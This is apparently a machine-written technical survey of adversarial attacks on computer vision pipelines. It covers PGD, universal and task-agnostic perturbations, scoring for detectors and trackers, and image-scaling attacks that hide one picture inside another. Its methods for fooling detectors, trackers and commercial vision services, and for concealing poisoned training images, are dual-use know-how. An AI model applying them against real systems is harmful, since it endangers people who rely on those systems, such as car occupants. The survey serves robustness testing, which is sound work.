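# Tailored and generic adversarial attacks on computer vision pipelines

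## Adversarial perturbations, vision pipelines and the terms of a fair test

An adversarial perturbation is a small, deliberately computed change to an image that makes a computer vision system fail. Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported the first ones in 2013, against networks that assign a single label to an image. In one case, a faint pattern added to a photograph of a dog made the network label it "ostrich". *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (Akhtar, Mian and colleagues, 2021) traces how the same weakness turned up in networks that locate objects, outline them and follow them through video. Many published attacks target one such network in isolation, but a working product usually chains several. The whole chain, from camera to decision, is called a vision pipeline.

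In a car with a camera behind the windscreen, software first shrinks each frame to the networks' input size. An object detector then draws boxes around cars and pedestrians, each with a confidence score, and non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes duplicate boxes. A segmentation network assigns every pixel a class, such as road or pavement. The two networks may share a feature extractor (the backbone) and differ only in their final part (the head). A tracker matches the new boxes to the objects it is already following (data association), and a planner uses the resulting tracks to decide whether to brake. Each step can reduce or amplify an error from the one before, so a test result for one network is weak evidence of how the car will behave.

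### Projected gradient descent

Suppose a model gives the correct output for an image. The attacker looks for a perturbation that changes this output while its size stays within a budget, written ε. Usually ε is the largest change allowed to any pixel, and 8 of the 255 intensity levels is a common value. The standard search method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used both to attack classifiers and to train more resistant ones. Its update rule is

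$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\right)$$

where x is the image, θ the model's weights, y the correct answer and L the loss, a number that grows as the output gets worse. In order:

1. Start from a random point within ε of the original image.
2. Compute the gradient, which gives for every pixel the direction of change that raises the loss.
3. Move every pixel by a fixed step α in that direction, ignoring how steep the gradient is.
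4. Clip (the Π in the formula): return any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value to the limit, and keep all values between 0 and 255.
5. Repeat from the second step.

For example, in an image of two pixels with values 100 and 200, a budget of 8 lets the first pixel range from 92 to 108 and the second from 192 to 208. If the random start is (107, 197) and the gradient there is (0.4, −1.5), a step of 2 raises the first pixel by 2 and lowers the second by 2, because only the gradient's signs count. This gives (109, 195). Clipping lowers 109 to 108, the top of its range, and leaves 195 unchanged, so the next step starts from (108, 195).

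The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the version with a single step of size ε. More steps let the search correct its direction. *GraphRectify* (2026), a paper on detecting adversarial images, evaluates with 20 steps of 2/255 at ε = 8/255. Eight of those steps could move a pixel from one limit to the other, so the search has enough steps to reverse direction.

Mądry and colleagues tested whether PGD is strong enough to serve as a benchmark by restarting it 100,000 times around the same small image of a handwritten digit or everyday object. Each time, the loss rose quickly, levelled off and ended at nearly the same value, though the end points lay far apart. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, but granted that isolated worse cases might exist. This evidence comes from classifiers and does not automatically carry over to trackers, whose matching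 step may return no useful gradient.

### Three choices behind "tailored" and "generic"

The loss is the part of PGD that ties it to a task. A tailored attack uses a loss written for one component or task of the pipeline. "Generic" is more ambiguous, because a perturbation can be generic across images, tasks or models, and these are separate choices.

The best-known generic perturbations work across many images. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) computed one fixed pattern per network from 10,000 images and added it unchanged to 50,000 others. With a budget of 10 levels, it changed the label on 78% to 94% of them, depending on the network. These perturbations are still tailored to the task of classification, because the algorithm works by pushing images over a classifier's decision boundaries. How well they transferred to other networks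 varied. The pattern computed on VGG-19 fooled five other networks on 54% to 74% of images, but the one computed on GoogLeNet fooled other networks on only 39% to 46%, against 79% for GoogLeNet itself. The perturbations are therefore "doubly universal", meaning general across both images and networks, only to some extent, as the researchers acknowledge.

A universal perturbation can also be tailored to a tracker. In *Efficient universal shuffle attack for visual object tracking*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2022) attacked Siamese trackers, which find a target by comparing a stored template of it with a search region in each new frame. They optimised the perturbation to distort the tracker's features, lower its confidence in every candidate box, and make the predicted box shrink and drift. One pattern with a budget of 16 levels, added to the search regions of every video, cut the precision of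 the tracker SiamRPN++ from 90.5% to 32.7%, where precision is the share of frames in which the predicted centre lies close to the true one. *A Simple and Strong Baseline for Universal Targeted Attacks* (2021) adds a universal perturbation to the template and a small universal patch to the search images, so that the tracker follows the patch. *Structured Universal Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection for Video Sequences* (2025) computes fixed patterns against detectors. For segmentation networks, *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021) describes patterns that make the network output one predetermined map for any input, or erase a single class from its map.

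The reverse combination also exists. *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack that is image-specific, because it runs PGD separately on each image, but whose loss uses no task's output. The loss only drives the backbone's features away from their original values, so classification and segmentation heads that share the backbone can both fail. The attacker still needs the backbone's weights. *Segment (Almost) Nothing* (2023) similarly attacks promptable segmentation models by distorting the image encoder's output, which is the same whatever the prompt. The paper then adapts the method to produce a universal perturbation, which changes the first choice but not the other two.

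In *Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Mopuri, Ganeshan and Babu (2018) maximise the activity of a network's layers without using any images or labels, and apply this objective to recognition, segmentation and depth estimation. The patterns are less generic than the objective, because the method computes each one on a network already trained for a particular task, and Mopuri, Ganeshan and Babu call them "task specific". A tester who reads only the title might wrongly expect one pattern to disable the whole pipeline.

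### What to fix before the first attack

In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) say that every evaluation should state a threat model, which specifies the attacker's knowledge, capabilities and goals. Without one, they argue, a claim of robustness either cannot be disproved by any experiment or can be disproved by a trivial one.

An attacker knows the model's architecture and weights in a white-box test but not in a black-box test. Some black-box attackers can query the model and see confidence scores, some see only labels, and some must compute the perturbation on another model and hope it transfers. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming full knowledge, both on the old cryptographic principle that designs become known and because a model that resists a white-box attacker also resists a black-box one, while the reverse does not hold. Published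 work also leans towards white-box attacks. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists 29 adversarial attacks on visual perception, 20 of them white-box. In a pipeline, the attacker's knowledge can differ by component. For example, an attacker may have downloaded the public backbone but know nothing of the tracker's thresholds.

An attacker's capabilities depend on whether the attack is digital or physical. In a digital attack, the attacker edits pixel values. The stage at which this happens matters, because a pattern only has to survive resizing if it is added to the full-size frame. In a physical attack, the attacker changes the scene itself, for instance with a printed sign, and the camera records the change. An adversarial patch can be used in either setting. It covers one region and may change the pixels there by any amount, so a tester has to limit its area and position.

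For perturbations spread over the whole image, the budget is a norm, a measure of size:

- ℓ∞ is the largest change to any one pixel value, and ε means this unless a paper states otherwise.
- ℓ2 is the square root of the summed squared changes, so a few large changes can cost as much as many small ones.
- ℓ1 is the sum of the absolute changes.
- ℓ0 is the number of values changed, however strongly.

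Perturbation limits stated in different norms or units can't be compared without conversion. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used limits of 10 for ℓ∞ and 2,000 for ℓ2, where an average image measures about 250 and 50,000 respectively. Pulfer and colleagues cap the change to each pixel at 8/255, or 8 levels, but also hold the average distortion to a signal-to-noise ratio of 40 decibels, or a root-mean-square change of about 2.5 levels. Comparing their attack with one that changed every pixel by 8 levels would be unfair because the other attack would exceed the limit on average distortion. Norms are also a poor model of real attackers, as Carlini and colleagues acknowledge. They defend using norms because a system that fails under a small norm will almost certainly fail under more realistic attacks as well.

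An attacker may seek any wrong output or a particular one (a targeted attack), such as a pedestrian labelled as road. A pipeline that must react in real time can also fail by responding too late. A perturbation that fills the detector's output with spurious boxes increases the number of comparisons in non-maximum suppression (NMS), and the delay can matter even if every real object is still detected. Measuring accuracy alone will not reveal this delay, so the tester has to decide beforehand whether to time the pipeline.

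### Scores for images, boxes and tracks

The usual score for attacks on classifiers is the attack success rate, or fooling rate, which has at least two definitions. Akhtar and colleagues count the adversarial images that the model classifies incorrectly, while Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues count the images whose predicted label changes. If a model already misclassifies 20 of 100 clean images, an attack that does nothing scores 20% by the first definition and zero by the second.

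Segmentation uses intersection over union (IoU). For one class, it is the number of pixels that both the network and the human annotation assign to the class, divided by the number that either assigns to it. The mean over classes, mIoU, can hide a dangerous result. On a street benchmark with 19 classes, an attack that reduces pedestrian IoU from 80% to zero and leaves the other classes unchanged lowers mIoU by only about 4 points.

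Detection is scored by mean average precision (mAP). The predicted boxes are ranked by confidence, and a box counts as correct if it overlaps a true object by at least a set IoU, often 0.5. At each point in the list, precision is the share of boxes so far that are correct, and recall is the share of true objects found so far. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall, after replacing each precision with the highest value at that point or further down the list, and mAP is the mean over classes. For example, if an image contains two pedestrians and the detector returns three boxes that are correct, wrong and correct in order of confidence, precision is 1 up to a recall of one half and 2/3 from there on, so average precision is 0.83. False boxes ranked below the last correct one do not lower average precision. An attack that adds many low-confidence boxes could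 therefore slow the pipeline while barely changing mAP.

A tracker can lose an object, invent one, or confuse the identities of two, and the three common scores weigh these errors differently. Multiple object tracking accuracy (MOTA) is

$$\mathrm{MOTA} = 1 - \frac{FN + FP + IDSW}{GT}$$

where FN counts missed objects, FP false boxes, IDSW identity switches and GT the true objects, all summed over frames. Nothing limits the number of false boxes, so the fraction can exceed 1 and the score can fall below zero; *MOTChallenge* (2020), a tracking benchmark, gives its range as minus infinity to 100%. IDF1 first pairs each true trajectory with at most one predicted trajectory, then divides the detections that agree under this pairing by themselves plus half of all the detections left over on either side. Luiten, Ošep and colleagues (2020) introduced a third score in *HOTA*, because in their analysis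 MOTA overemphasises detection and IDF1 association. HOTA is the square root of DetA × AssA, averaged over 19 overlap thresholds. DetA is the number of correct detections divided by correct, missed and false ones together. AssA applies the same kind of ratio to identities: for each correct detection, it asks how far the predicted track and the true track coincide over the whole video.

The formulas give very different results for the same attack. The table shows these results for one car visible in 100 frames, assuming the tracker's box fits exactly in every frame where it finds the car.

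| Tracker's output under attack | MOTA | IDF1 | HOTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car found in every frame, identity changes once, halfway | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Car found in the first 50 frames only | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Car found in every frame, plus 150 false boxes with other identities | −0.50 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| No output at all | 0 | 0 | 0 |

MOTA alone makes an attack on data association look harmless, and it scores a tracker that reports nothing above one that follows the car but also reports objects that aren't there. Reporting DetA and AssA separately shows whether the perturbation caused detection errors or association errors.

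### Common faults

The easiest mistake in comparing attacks is probably to give them unequal amounts of computation. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) point out that some attacks restart internally or search for their own settings, and so use far more computation than others under the same ε. Their benchmark, AttackBench, counts every forward and backward pass through the model and keeps the best perturbation found within the budget, even if it isn't the last. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) extends this to three query budgets for each of the four norms. Both score each attack over a range of ε, because the ranking of attacks can change with ε.

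Sometimes an attack looks weak because of how it was coded. Cinà and colleagues compared 102 attacks by how closely each approached the best result any of them achieved. The same attack, a PGD variant called APGD, scored 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another. The researchers attribute such gaps to details like the number of restarts or the choice of loss. A tester who used the second library would have judged the model far safer than it was.

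Too few steps, or steps too small to reach the limit, have the same effect, which multiplying the number of steps by their size can reveal. Pulfer and colleagues list 50 steps of 0.0004 on a scale from 0 to 1. If those are signed steps, a pixel can move by at most 0.02, or about 5 levels, which is below the cap of 8. (Their printed algorithm omits the sign function, so the real reach depends on the gradients.) A weak iterative attack can also show up in the results, because more search should not do less damage. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) found that in the original evaluation of a defence named Sabre, the model stayed more accurate under 100 iterations of PGD than under a single step of FGSM.

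The Sabre evaluation also lacked a random-noise control, which takes very little effort to run. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that their universal perturbation fooled the network CaffeNet on 85% of images, while random vectors of equal ℓ2 size fooled it on 10%, so most of the effect came from the pattern. Liu and colleagues compare their tracker attack with an earlier attack but report no comparison with random noise at the same 16 levels, so it is unclear how much of the drop any disturbance of that strength would have caused. For an ℓ∞ budget, the control should add or subtract the full ε at random in every pixel. Noise drawn uniformly from the allowed range has only about 58% of that root-mean-square size, which makes the attack look stronger by comparison.

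Finally, a test can mislead if it ignores rounding. A camera pipeline handles whole intensity levels, so saving an image may erase a perturbation made up only of fractions of a level. Pulfer and colleagues round their adversarial images, save them as ordinary files and reload them before scoring.

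## How to build a generic baseline

A generic baseline is used to measure how much a tailored attack gains from knowledge of its target. If a perturbation designed for a tracker does no more damage than one computed without using that tracker, the attacker gained nothing by knowing it. Two kinds of generic attack can serve as baselines: universal perturbations, which are generic across images, and task-agnostic attacks, which are generic across tasks.

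### One pattern for many images

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built their universal perturbation, v, one image at a time:

1. Start from v = 0 and a set of training images.
2. Add v to the next image. If the network's label changes, move on to another image.
3. Otherwise, find the smallest extra change that carries the image over the nearest decision boundary, the surface where the classifier switches from one label to another.
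4. Add that change to v and bring the sum back within the budget.
5. Go through the set again until v changes the label of a chosen share of the training images.

The procedure needs no human annotations, because it checks only whether the network's own label changes. With a budget of 10 levels and 10,000 training images from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the fooling rate on new images stayed within 2 percentage points of the rate on the training images. With 500 images, fewer than one per class, the pattern for GoogLeNet still fooled the network on more than 30% of new images. Shuffling the training images into five random orders gave five patterns with almost no correlation between them, so a tester can produce several baselines from the same data.

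The third step makes the algorithm slow, since it solves a separate optimisation problem for each image. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, instead treat the pattern as if it were a network's weights. They draw 32 images at random, average the gradient of the loss over them, update v with the standard optimiser Adam, rescale v to the budget and repeat this 1,000 times. For an untargeted attack they minimise

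$$L = \max\left(C_y(x+v) - \max_{i \neq y} C_i(x+v),\ -\kappa\right)$$

where C_i is the network's raw score (logit) for class i and y is the correct class. The loss is positive while the correct class leads and negative once another class overtakes it. It cannot fall below −κ, so an image that v already fools by that margin no longer influences the gradient, and the search turns to the images that still resist.

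At the same budget of 10 levels, this pattern scored 95.0% on VGG-19 and 90.1% on ResNet-152, compared with 77.8% and 84.0% for the original algorithm. Part of the gain may come from a difference in scoring. Zhang and colleagues describe their rate as the share of images that are misclassified, while the original rate is the share whose labels change. On a network that mislabels 25% of clean images, a pattern that changes 78% of all labels would score about 83% by the newer definition. Most of the improvement on VGG-19 is probably real, since 83% is still well short of 95%. The method may not need less data, though, because 1,000 batches of 32 can contain up to 32,000 different images.

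### Disturbing internal features

A task-agnostic attack needs a measure of how far the features have moved. Pulfer and colleagues use the cosine of the angle between the clean and the attacked features, which is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The attack minimises

$$L = \cos\left(f(x') - \mu,\ f(x) - \mu\right)$$

where f is the backbone, x the clean image, x′ the attacked one and μ the average of the features over a set of ordinary images. The average matters because the features of some backbones all lie far from zero in roughly the same direction. Suppose that μ is (10, 0), the clean features are (10, 1) and the attacked ones (10, −1). Without subtracting μ, the cosine is 0.98 and the attack appears to have failed. With it, the two vectors become (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the cosine is −1.

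When the attacked image equals the clean one, the cosine in this loss is at its maximum, so its gradient is zero. The algorithm published by Pulfer and colleagues starts at that point, where only rounding errors could move it. Starting from a random point within the budget, as PGD does, avoids the problem.

In *As Firm As Their Foundations*, Hu, Gu and colleagues (2024) compute the cosine separately for each patch of the image and sum it over all layers. They argue that an attacker who doesn't know the task can't know which regions matter, so should damage them all. Using only the public image encoder of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text, they degraded more than 20 models for segmentation, detection, captioning and answering questions about images. The attack had a budget of 8 levels and ran for 250 steps. It did more damage than two older feature losses, dispersion reduction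 and one that maximises the distance between clean and attacked features.

Lu, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Cross-task Black-Box Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Dispersion Reduction*, compare their method to lowering the contrast of a photograph until its objects disappear. The attack runs the image through an ordinary classifier up to a middle layer, computes the standard deviation of the values there, and changes the pixels step by step to reduce it. It never compares these values with those of the clean image, so its gradient does not vanish at the start.

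A small example shows why flattening the features hurts. Suppose that a layer outputs (4, 0, 2), and that the correct class weights these values by (1, −1, 0) and a wrong class by (0, 0, 1). The correct class scores 4 and the wrong one 2. If the attack moves every value halfway towards their mean, the layer outputs (3, 1, 2) and the classes tie at 2. If it flattens them completely, to (2, 2, 2), the correct class scores 0 and loses. In general, for a small step, the change in the correct score is

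$$\Delta y_c \propto -\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w_c, a)}{\mathrm{Std}(a)}$$

where a stands for the features and w_c for the weights of the correct class. A class scores highly when its weights are large where the features are large, which makes the covariance positive, so the score falls. The same reasoning applies to any output that responds to a pattern in the features, such as a detector's confidence in a box. It assumes that the rest of the network is linear, however, and it does not guarantee that a wrong output overtakes the correct one.

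Lu and colleagues used dispersion reduction to compute perturbations of up to 16 levels on three classifiers, then tried them on other networks. Averaged over five detectors and two datasets, mAP under attack was 12.8, against 16.7 for the best competing method, which attacks the classifier's labels using shifted and resized copies of the image. Their results table shows that the 16.7 combines runs at the competitor's default of 20 steps with runs at 100 steps, the number dispersion reduction used. At 100 steps the competitor averages 14.7, which halves the lead. The segmentation averages, 20.0 and 25.9 mIoU, mix the settings in the same way.

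The attack also worked on four commercial cloud services. With perturbations computed on VGG-16, the labelling service gave its original answer for only 23% of images, and a text reader recognised 4.1% of the words it had read in the unperturbed images. Each test used 100 images, and at least one of the competing attacks again had only 20 steps. The results are therefore better evidence that the attack disrupts a range of services than of how much it outperforms other methods.

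The comparison by Hu and colleagues has a similar weakness. They applied dispersion reduction to all layers, although Lu and colleagues had designed it for one layer. The loss they print for it also has a minus sign, so an attack that minimises this loss would increase dispersion. The sign may be a misprint, but a tester should check the code before concluding that the cosine loss is stronger.

### Why one pattern can fool a network on most images

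Random noise has to be very strong to change most predicted labels. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that it needs an ℓ2 norm of about 20,000 on ImageNet photographs, ten times the limit for their universal perturbation. If the decision boundaries near different images were oriented in unrelated directions, no single pattern could do much better than noise.

"Universal Adversarial Perturbations" examined which way the decision boundaries face by computing the smallest label-changing perturbation for each of many images. Each such perturbation is perpendicular (normal) to the boundary it reaches. A singular value decomposition, which finds the directions that account for most of a set of vectors, showed that relatively few directions describe most of these normals. A random vector built from the first 100 directions fooled CaffeNet on 38% of new images, compared with 10% for an ordinary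 random vector. The universal perturbation fooled it on 85%, so the shared normals leave much of the effect unexplained.

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for the rest of the explanation in the shape of the decision boundaries. They first proved that if the boundaries are flat and their normals lie almost entirely in m of the d dimensions of image space, a pattern of a size proportional to √m is enough to fool the classifier on most images, provided the attacker may either add or subtract it. Random noise needs a size proportional to √d. The theorem predicts small patterns for linear classifiers, where m is at most the number of classes minus one. For deep networks, m is usually larger than the number of classes, and the predicted pattern is too big to explain the smaller ones the algorithm finds.

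According to their second theorem, curvature closes the gap. A sideways step from an image reaches a boundary sooner if the boundary curves around the image than if it is flat. If the boundaries near most images curve in the same directions, a small pattern along those directions crosses most of them. The researchers tested this on LeNet, a small network, with tiny photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset. They used 100 images to find the directions of greatest average curvature, then drew random vectors from among those directions. These vectors fooled the network on nearly 85% of new images, about as many as the original algorithm, which needed at least 2,000 images. Vectors drawn from the shared normals did worse. The evidence is less direct for the larger CaffeNet. In cross-sections of its boundary, universal perturbations pointed along strongly curved directions, while the boundary was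 nearly flat along random directions.

Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, search for shared directions without computing any boundary. They use the Jacobian J(x) of a hidden layer, a matrix that records how much each feature changes when each pixel changes slightly. For a small pattern v, the features move by about J(x)v, so the method looks for the v of a given size that maximises

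$$\sum_x \lVert J(x)\,v \rVert_q^q$$

over a batch of images. The solution is a generalised singular vector of the stacked Jacobians. An iterative procedure, the power method, finds it by repeatedly multiplying a trial vector by the Jacobians and their transposes and rescaling it. Stored in full, the matrix for 64 images would take about 30 terabytes, but the products can be computed without storing it.

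A pattern computed from 64 images, using an early layer of VGG-19 and changing each pixel by at most 10 levels, changed the predicted label on 60% of 50,000 images. Computing the pattern from only 16 images lowered this to 56%. In the same researchers' tests, the original algorithm reached about 20% with 128 images.

This approach is closely linked to the geometric account, because the normal to a boundary between two classes is proportional to the difference between two rows of the Jacobian of the network's final scores. If many normals share a direction, a small change in that direction strongly affects those scores for many images. The 60% fooling rate from a linear approximation does not necessarily contradict the claim that curvature is decisive, because Khrulkov and Oseledets linearise only the early layers, and the later ones can still curve the boundary. The two sets of experiments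 also used very different networks and images.

Zhang and colleagues base their account on how the network responds to the pattern. They feed it the image alone, the pattern alone and the sum of the two, and compare the three lists of class scores. They count the pattern as dominant if the scores for the sum correlate more with those for the pattern than with those for the image. They first checked this measure on 1,000 pairs of ordinary photographs. In 445 of these pairs, the network gave the sum the same label as one of the photographs, and the higher correlation identified that photograph 96% of the time.

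For universal perturbations, the pattern correlated more strongly with the sum of the two than the image did. When the pattern targeted one class, the image's correlation was close to zero, and the researchers conclude that the pattern supplies the features while the image acts as noise. Perturbations computed for a single image, by contrast, had little effect on the network on their own and worked only in combination with that image. This account is consistent with an earlier observation that the first universal perturbations pushed most images into a few "dominant labels", although the algorithm did not target any particular label.

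If images are only background noise, the tester's choice of training images should matter little. Zhang and colleagues found that targeted patterns computed on photographs of everyday scenes from other datasets worked almost as well as those computed on ImageNet. Patterns computed on white images or random noise worked less well, so the background apparently needs some of the structure of natural photographs.

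The geometric and feature accounts are compatible, since the geometric account describes where the effective directions lie and the feature account describes how the network responds to them. Neither set of experiments tests one account against the other. The geometric account has stronger support on small networks, because it led to a new method of producing universal perturbations, and the method worked. The feature account rests largely on correlations, but it better explains why a tester does not need the original training data.

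### Choosing images and layers

The table gives fooling rates in per cent for a budget of 10 levels. The fooling rate is the share of changed labels, except in the two rows for batch gradients, where it is the share of misclassified images.

| Method | Images used | GoogLeNet | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original algorithm | 10,000 from ImageNet | 78.9 | 77.8 | 84.0 |
| Batch gradients | up to 32,000 from ImageNet | 88.9 | 95.0 | 90.1 |
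| Batch gradients, targeted patterns | up to 32,000 from the detection dataset COCO | 76.8 | 91.6 | 79.9 |
| Singular vector of an early layer | 64 from ImageNet | – | 60 | – |
| Maximum layer activity, by Mopuri and colleagues | none | 71.4 | 64.7 | 37.3 |

Patterns computed without any images are less effective, especially on ResNet-152. *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* lists a later method that trains on artificial jigsaw images and reaches a fooling rate of 65.4% on that network. Someone testing their own pipeline has camera images, so they have little reason to use either approach. Data-free patterns are more useful for representing an attacker who has the model but no images from the place where it will run. The tester should always measure the damage on images that were not used to compute the pattern. With video, these images should come from separate recordings, because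 neighbouring frames are almost identical.

Researchers have not agreed on the best layer to attack. Lu and colleagues got the strongest effect from the middle layers of VGG-16, because pixel changes within the budget had little effect on the spread in early layers, and the spread in late layers was already small. Khrulkov and Oseledets got better results from layers nearer the input, and Hu and colleagues attacked every layer. The tester should therefore try several layers on a few images outside the final test set and keep the layer whose attack damages the outputs most.

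These classifiers date from 2012 to 2015, so their fooling rates are not a standard for current backbones. The more recent measurements are of image-specific attacks. In 2025, Pulfer and colleagues ran their cosine attack on 18 backbones trained without labels, including several sizes of DINOv2, and found that it disrupted a range of tasks. *Beyond Classification* (2025) tests a denoising defence on three sizes of DINOv2. It reports the score on each task and the cosine similarity between the clean and attacked images' class tokens, which are vectors that summarise a whole image. To get a universal baseline for such a backbone, a tester can use the cosine loss in the batch procedure and average it over many images. The resulting pattern is generic across images and tasks, but it is still computed on one model.

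### Signs of a weak baseline

The tester should first check whether more steps do more damage, and lengthen the search until the score stops falling. In the experiments by Lu and colleagues, plain PGD on VGG-16 lowered the mAP of the detector YOLOv3 to 33.5 with 20 steps of one level, and to 21.6 with 100 steps of four levels, both with a budget of 16 levels. A tester who stopped at the first setting would have credited a rival attack with an advantage that came from its extra steps.

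The cosine similarity between clean and attacked features helps show why an attack failed. If it stays near 1, the search has gone wrong, perhaps because it started from the clean image or the features were not centred. If the similarity drops but the task's score does not, the attack may have changed features that the head does not use. For example, an attack on the class token may not affect a segmentation head that uses only the patch tokens.

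If a universal perturbation has a much higher fooling rate on its training images than on new ones, it was probably computed from too few images. If its rate is barely above that of random noise at full budget, it isn't working as an attack. The result also depends on the order of the training images, so one weak perturbation may be due to chance. The tester should compute several and report the strongest result along with the spread.

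## Attacks on image resizing and camera processing

In the baselines so far, the attacker's pixels reach the network unchanged, which rarely happens in a vision pipeline. An image signal processor first turns the sensor's raw readings into a colour image, and a scaling routine then shrinks that image to the network's input size. An attacker can target either step instead of the network.

### An image that changes when it shrinks

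In *Seeing is Not Believing*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2019) made a picture of a sheep, 672 pixels wide and 224 high, that turned into a picture of a wolf when software shrank it to 224 by 224. The classifier labelled the smaller picture "White Wolf", which was correct for the input it received.

Image-scaling attacks work because many scaling routines ignore most of the image. Nearest-neighbour scaling, the simplest kind, copies one input pixel for each output pixel, so shrinking an image fourfold in each direction uses only one input pixel in 16. Suppose a row of eight pixels all have the value 100, and the routine copies the first and the fifth. An attacker who wants the shrunken row to be (200, 0) sets the first pixel to 200 and the fifth to 0, and leaves the other six unchanged.

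Other routines compute each output pixel as a weighted sum over a small window of input pixels, called the kernel. Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, give an upper limit for the share r of pixels that such a routine reads:

$$r \le \frac{\sigma_h\,\sigma_v}{\beta_h\,\beta_v}$$

where β is the scaling ratio and σ the kernel width in pixels, horizontally and vertically. Each output pixel draws on at most σ_hσ_v input pixels, and there are β_hβ_v input pixels for every output pixel.

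The attacker starts with a source image S, which people should see, and a smaller target image T, which the network should receive. The attack is the smallest change Δ that solves

$$\min_\Delta \lVert \Delta \rVert_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert \mathrm{scale}(S+\Delta) - T \rVert_\infty \le \tau, \quad 0 \le S+\Delta \le 255$$

The first constraint keeps every pixel of the shrunken image within τ levels of the target, and the second keeps all pixel values valid. The limit τ differs from the budget ε because it applies only to the shrunken image and doesn't cap the change to any pixel of the full-size one. Xiao and colleagues set τ to 1% of the pixel range, or about 2.5 levels.

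The problem is easy to solve because scaling is linear. For an image A, the shrunken version is LAR, where L and R are fixed matrices that hold the routine's weights. The problem is therefore a quadratic program, which standard software solves without any gradient from the network. The result is image-specific and tailored to the scaling routine, but generic across all models and tasks that receive the same shrunken image.

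### Ratio, algorithm and library

How visible the attack is depends on how the routine spreads its weights. If one output pixel has to change by d levels, the smallest change to the input has length

$$\lVert \Delta \rVert_2 = \frac{|d|}{\lVert w \rVert_2}$$

where w is the list of weights in its window, provided that windows do not overlap and no pixel reaches 0 or 255. For a difference of 100 levels at a fourfold ratio, nearest-neighbour scaling requires a change of 100 levels in one pixel out of 16, or a root-mean-square change of 25 levels over the whole image. Area scaling, which takes the plain average of all 16 pixels, requires a change of 100 levels in every pixel. In that case, the attacker has to paint the target over the source.

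The table lists the kernel widths that Quiring and colleagues found in the source code of three widely used libraries, and the resulting upper limits on the share of pixels read.

| Routine | Kernel width in OpenCV and TensorFlow | Kernel width in Pillow | Share read by OpenCV and TensorFlow, fourfold | Share read by OpenCV and TensorFlow, eightfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 1 | 1 | 1/16 | 1/64 |
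| Bilinear | 2 | 2β | 1/4 | 1/16 |
| Bicubic | 4 | 4β | all | 1/4 |
| Area | β | β | all | all |

In Pillow, the window for "bilinear" scaling widens with the scaling ratio, but in OpenCV it does not. A tester who replaces one library with the other may therefore remove or introduce the weakness without changing any named setting. This comparison uses versions from 2019, so the tester should check the installed one. An algorithm that reads every pixel can still be vulnerable. At a fourfold ratio, bicubic scaling reads the whole image but gives the outer pixels of each window little weight, so a few pixels have most of the influence on the result.

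Quiring and colleagues tested the attack on 600 ImageNet photographs, using scaling ratios from 2 to 10 and the classifier VGG19. VGG19 assigned the target's class to the shrunken image almost regardless of the scaling routine, with the lowest success rate, 87%, for Pillow's bilinear scaling. The routines differed much more in how noticeable the attack was to people. When 36 participants named the classes they recognised in the full-size images, they missed most attacks on OpenCV and TensorFlow at ratios above 5, but always spotted the hidden picture in attacks on Pillow's bilinear and bicubic scaling. An attack rewritten for area scaling also controlled the label every time, but the target was visible in every image, and the average root-mean-square change was roughly 95 levels.

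Whether the manipulation is visible matters only if somebody looks at the full-size image. In a car, an attacker who can edit every frame could simply replace the frames, since no passenger would inspect them. The attack is more useful where people check images before a machine processes them, for example in a training set. *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks* (2020) examines how attackers can use it to conceal manipulated training images. Defences include area scaling and detectors such as the one in *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023).

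### What the attacker has to know

Kim, Zheng and colleagues (2020) point out in *Decamouflage* that the attacker needs to know only the scaling function and the input size, not the model or its training data. Both come from a short list of common choices, and Xiao and colleagues showed that an outsider can find them by trial. They considered 100 input sizes, two libraries and three algorithms, or 600 combinations. Each of their 150 probe images contained four hidden pictures, each of which would appear under only one combination, so the returned label identified the combination in use.

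They then hid the same sheep in 935 photographs and sent them to four commercial cloud services. Three services labelled every image as a sheep or goat, and the fourth tagged more than 60% of them "sheep" with over 90% confidence. These labels do not show that the sheep was invisible to people. The photographs measured 800 by 600 pixels, so shrinking them to 224 by 224 gives scaling ratios of only 3.6 and 2.7. Participants in a user study by Quiring and colleagues noticed attacks more easily at such low ratios.

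A scaling attack usually fails if the attacker guesses the preprocessing wrong. In *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020), the hidden picture almost never determined the label given by VGG, which used a different input size. But VGG did become worse at recognising the visible picture, so a failed attack can still reduce accuracy. Cropping before scaling moves the sampled positions, and blurring mixes the chosen pixels with their neighbours. According to Xiao and colleagues, an attacker who knows these operations can compensate for them if they are reversible.

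Because of this sensitivity, if a pipeline's detector and segmentation network shrink the same frame to different sizes, an attack on one network's input may leave the other's largely intact. The tester should therefore score both outputs.

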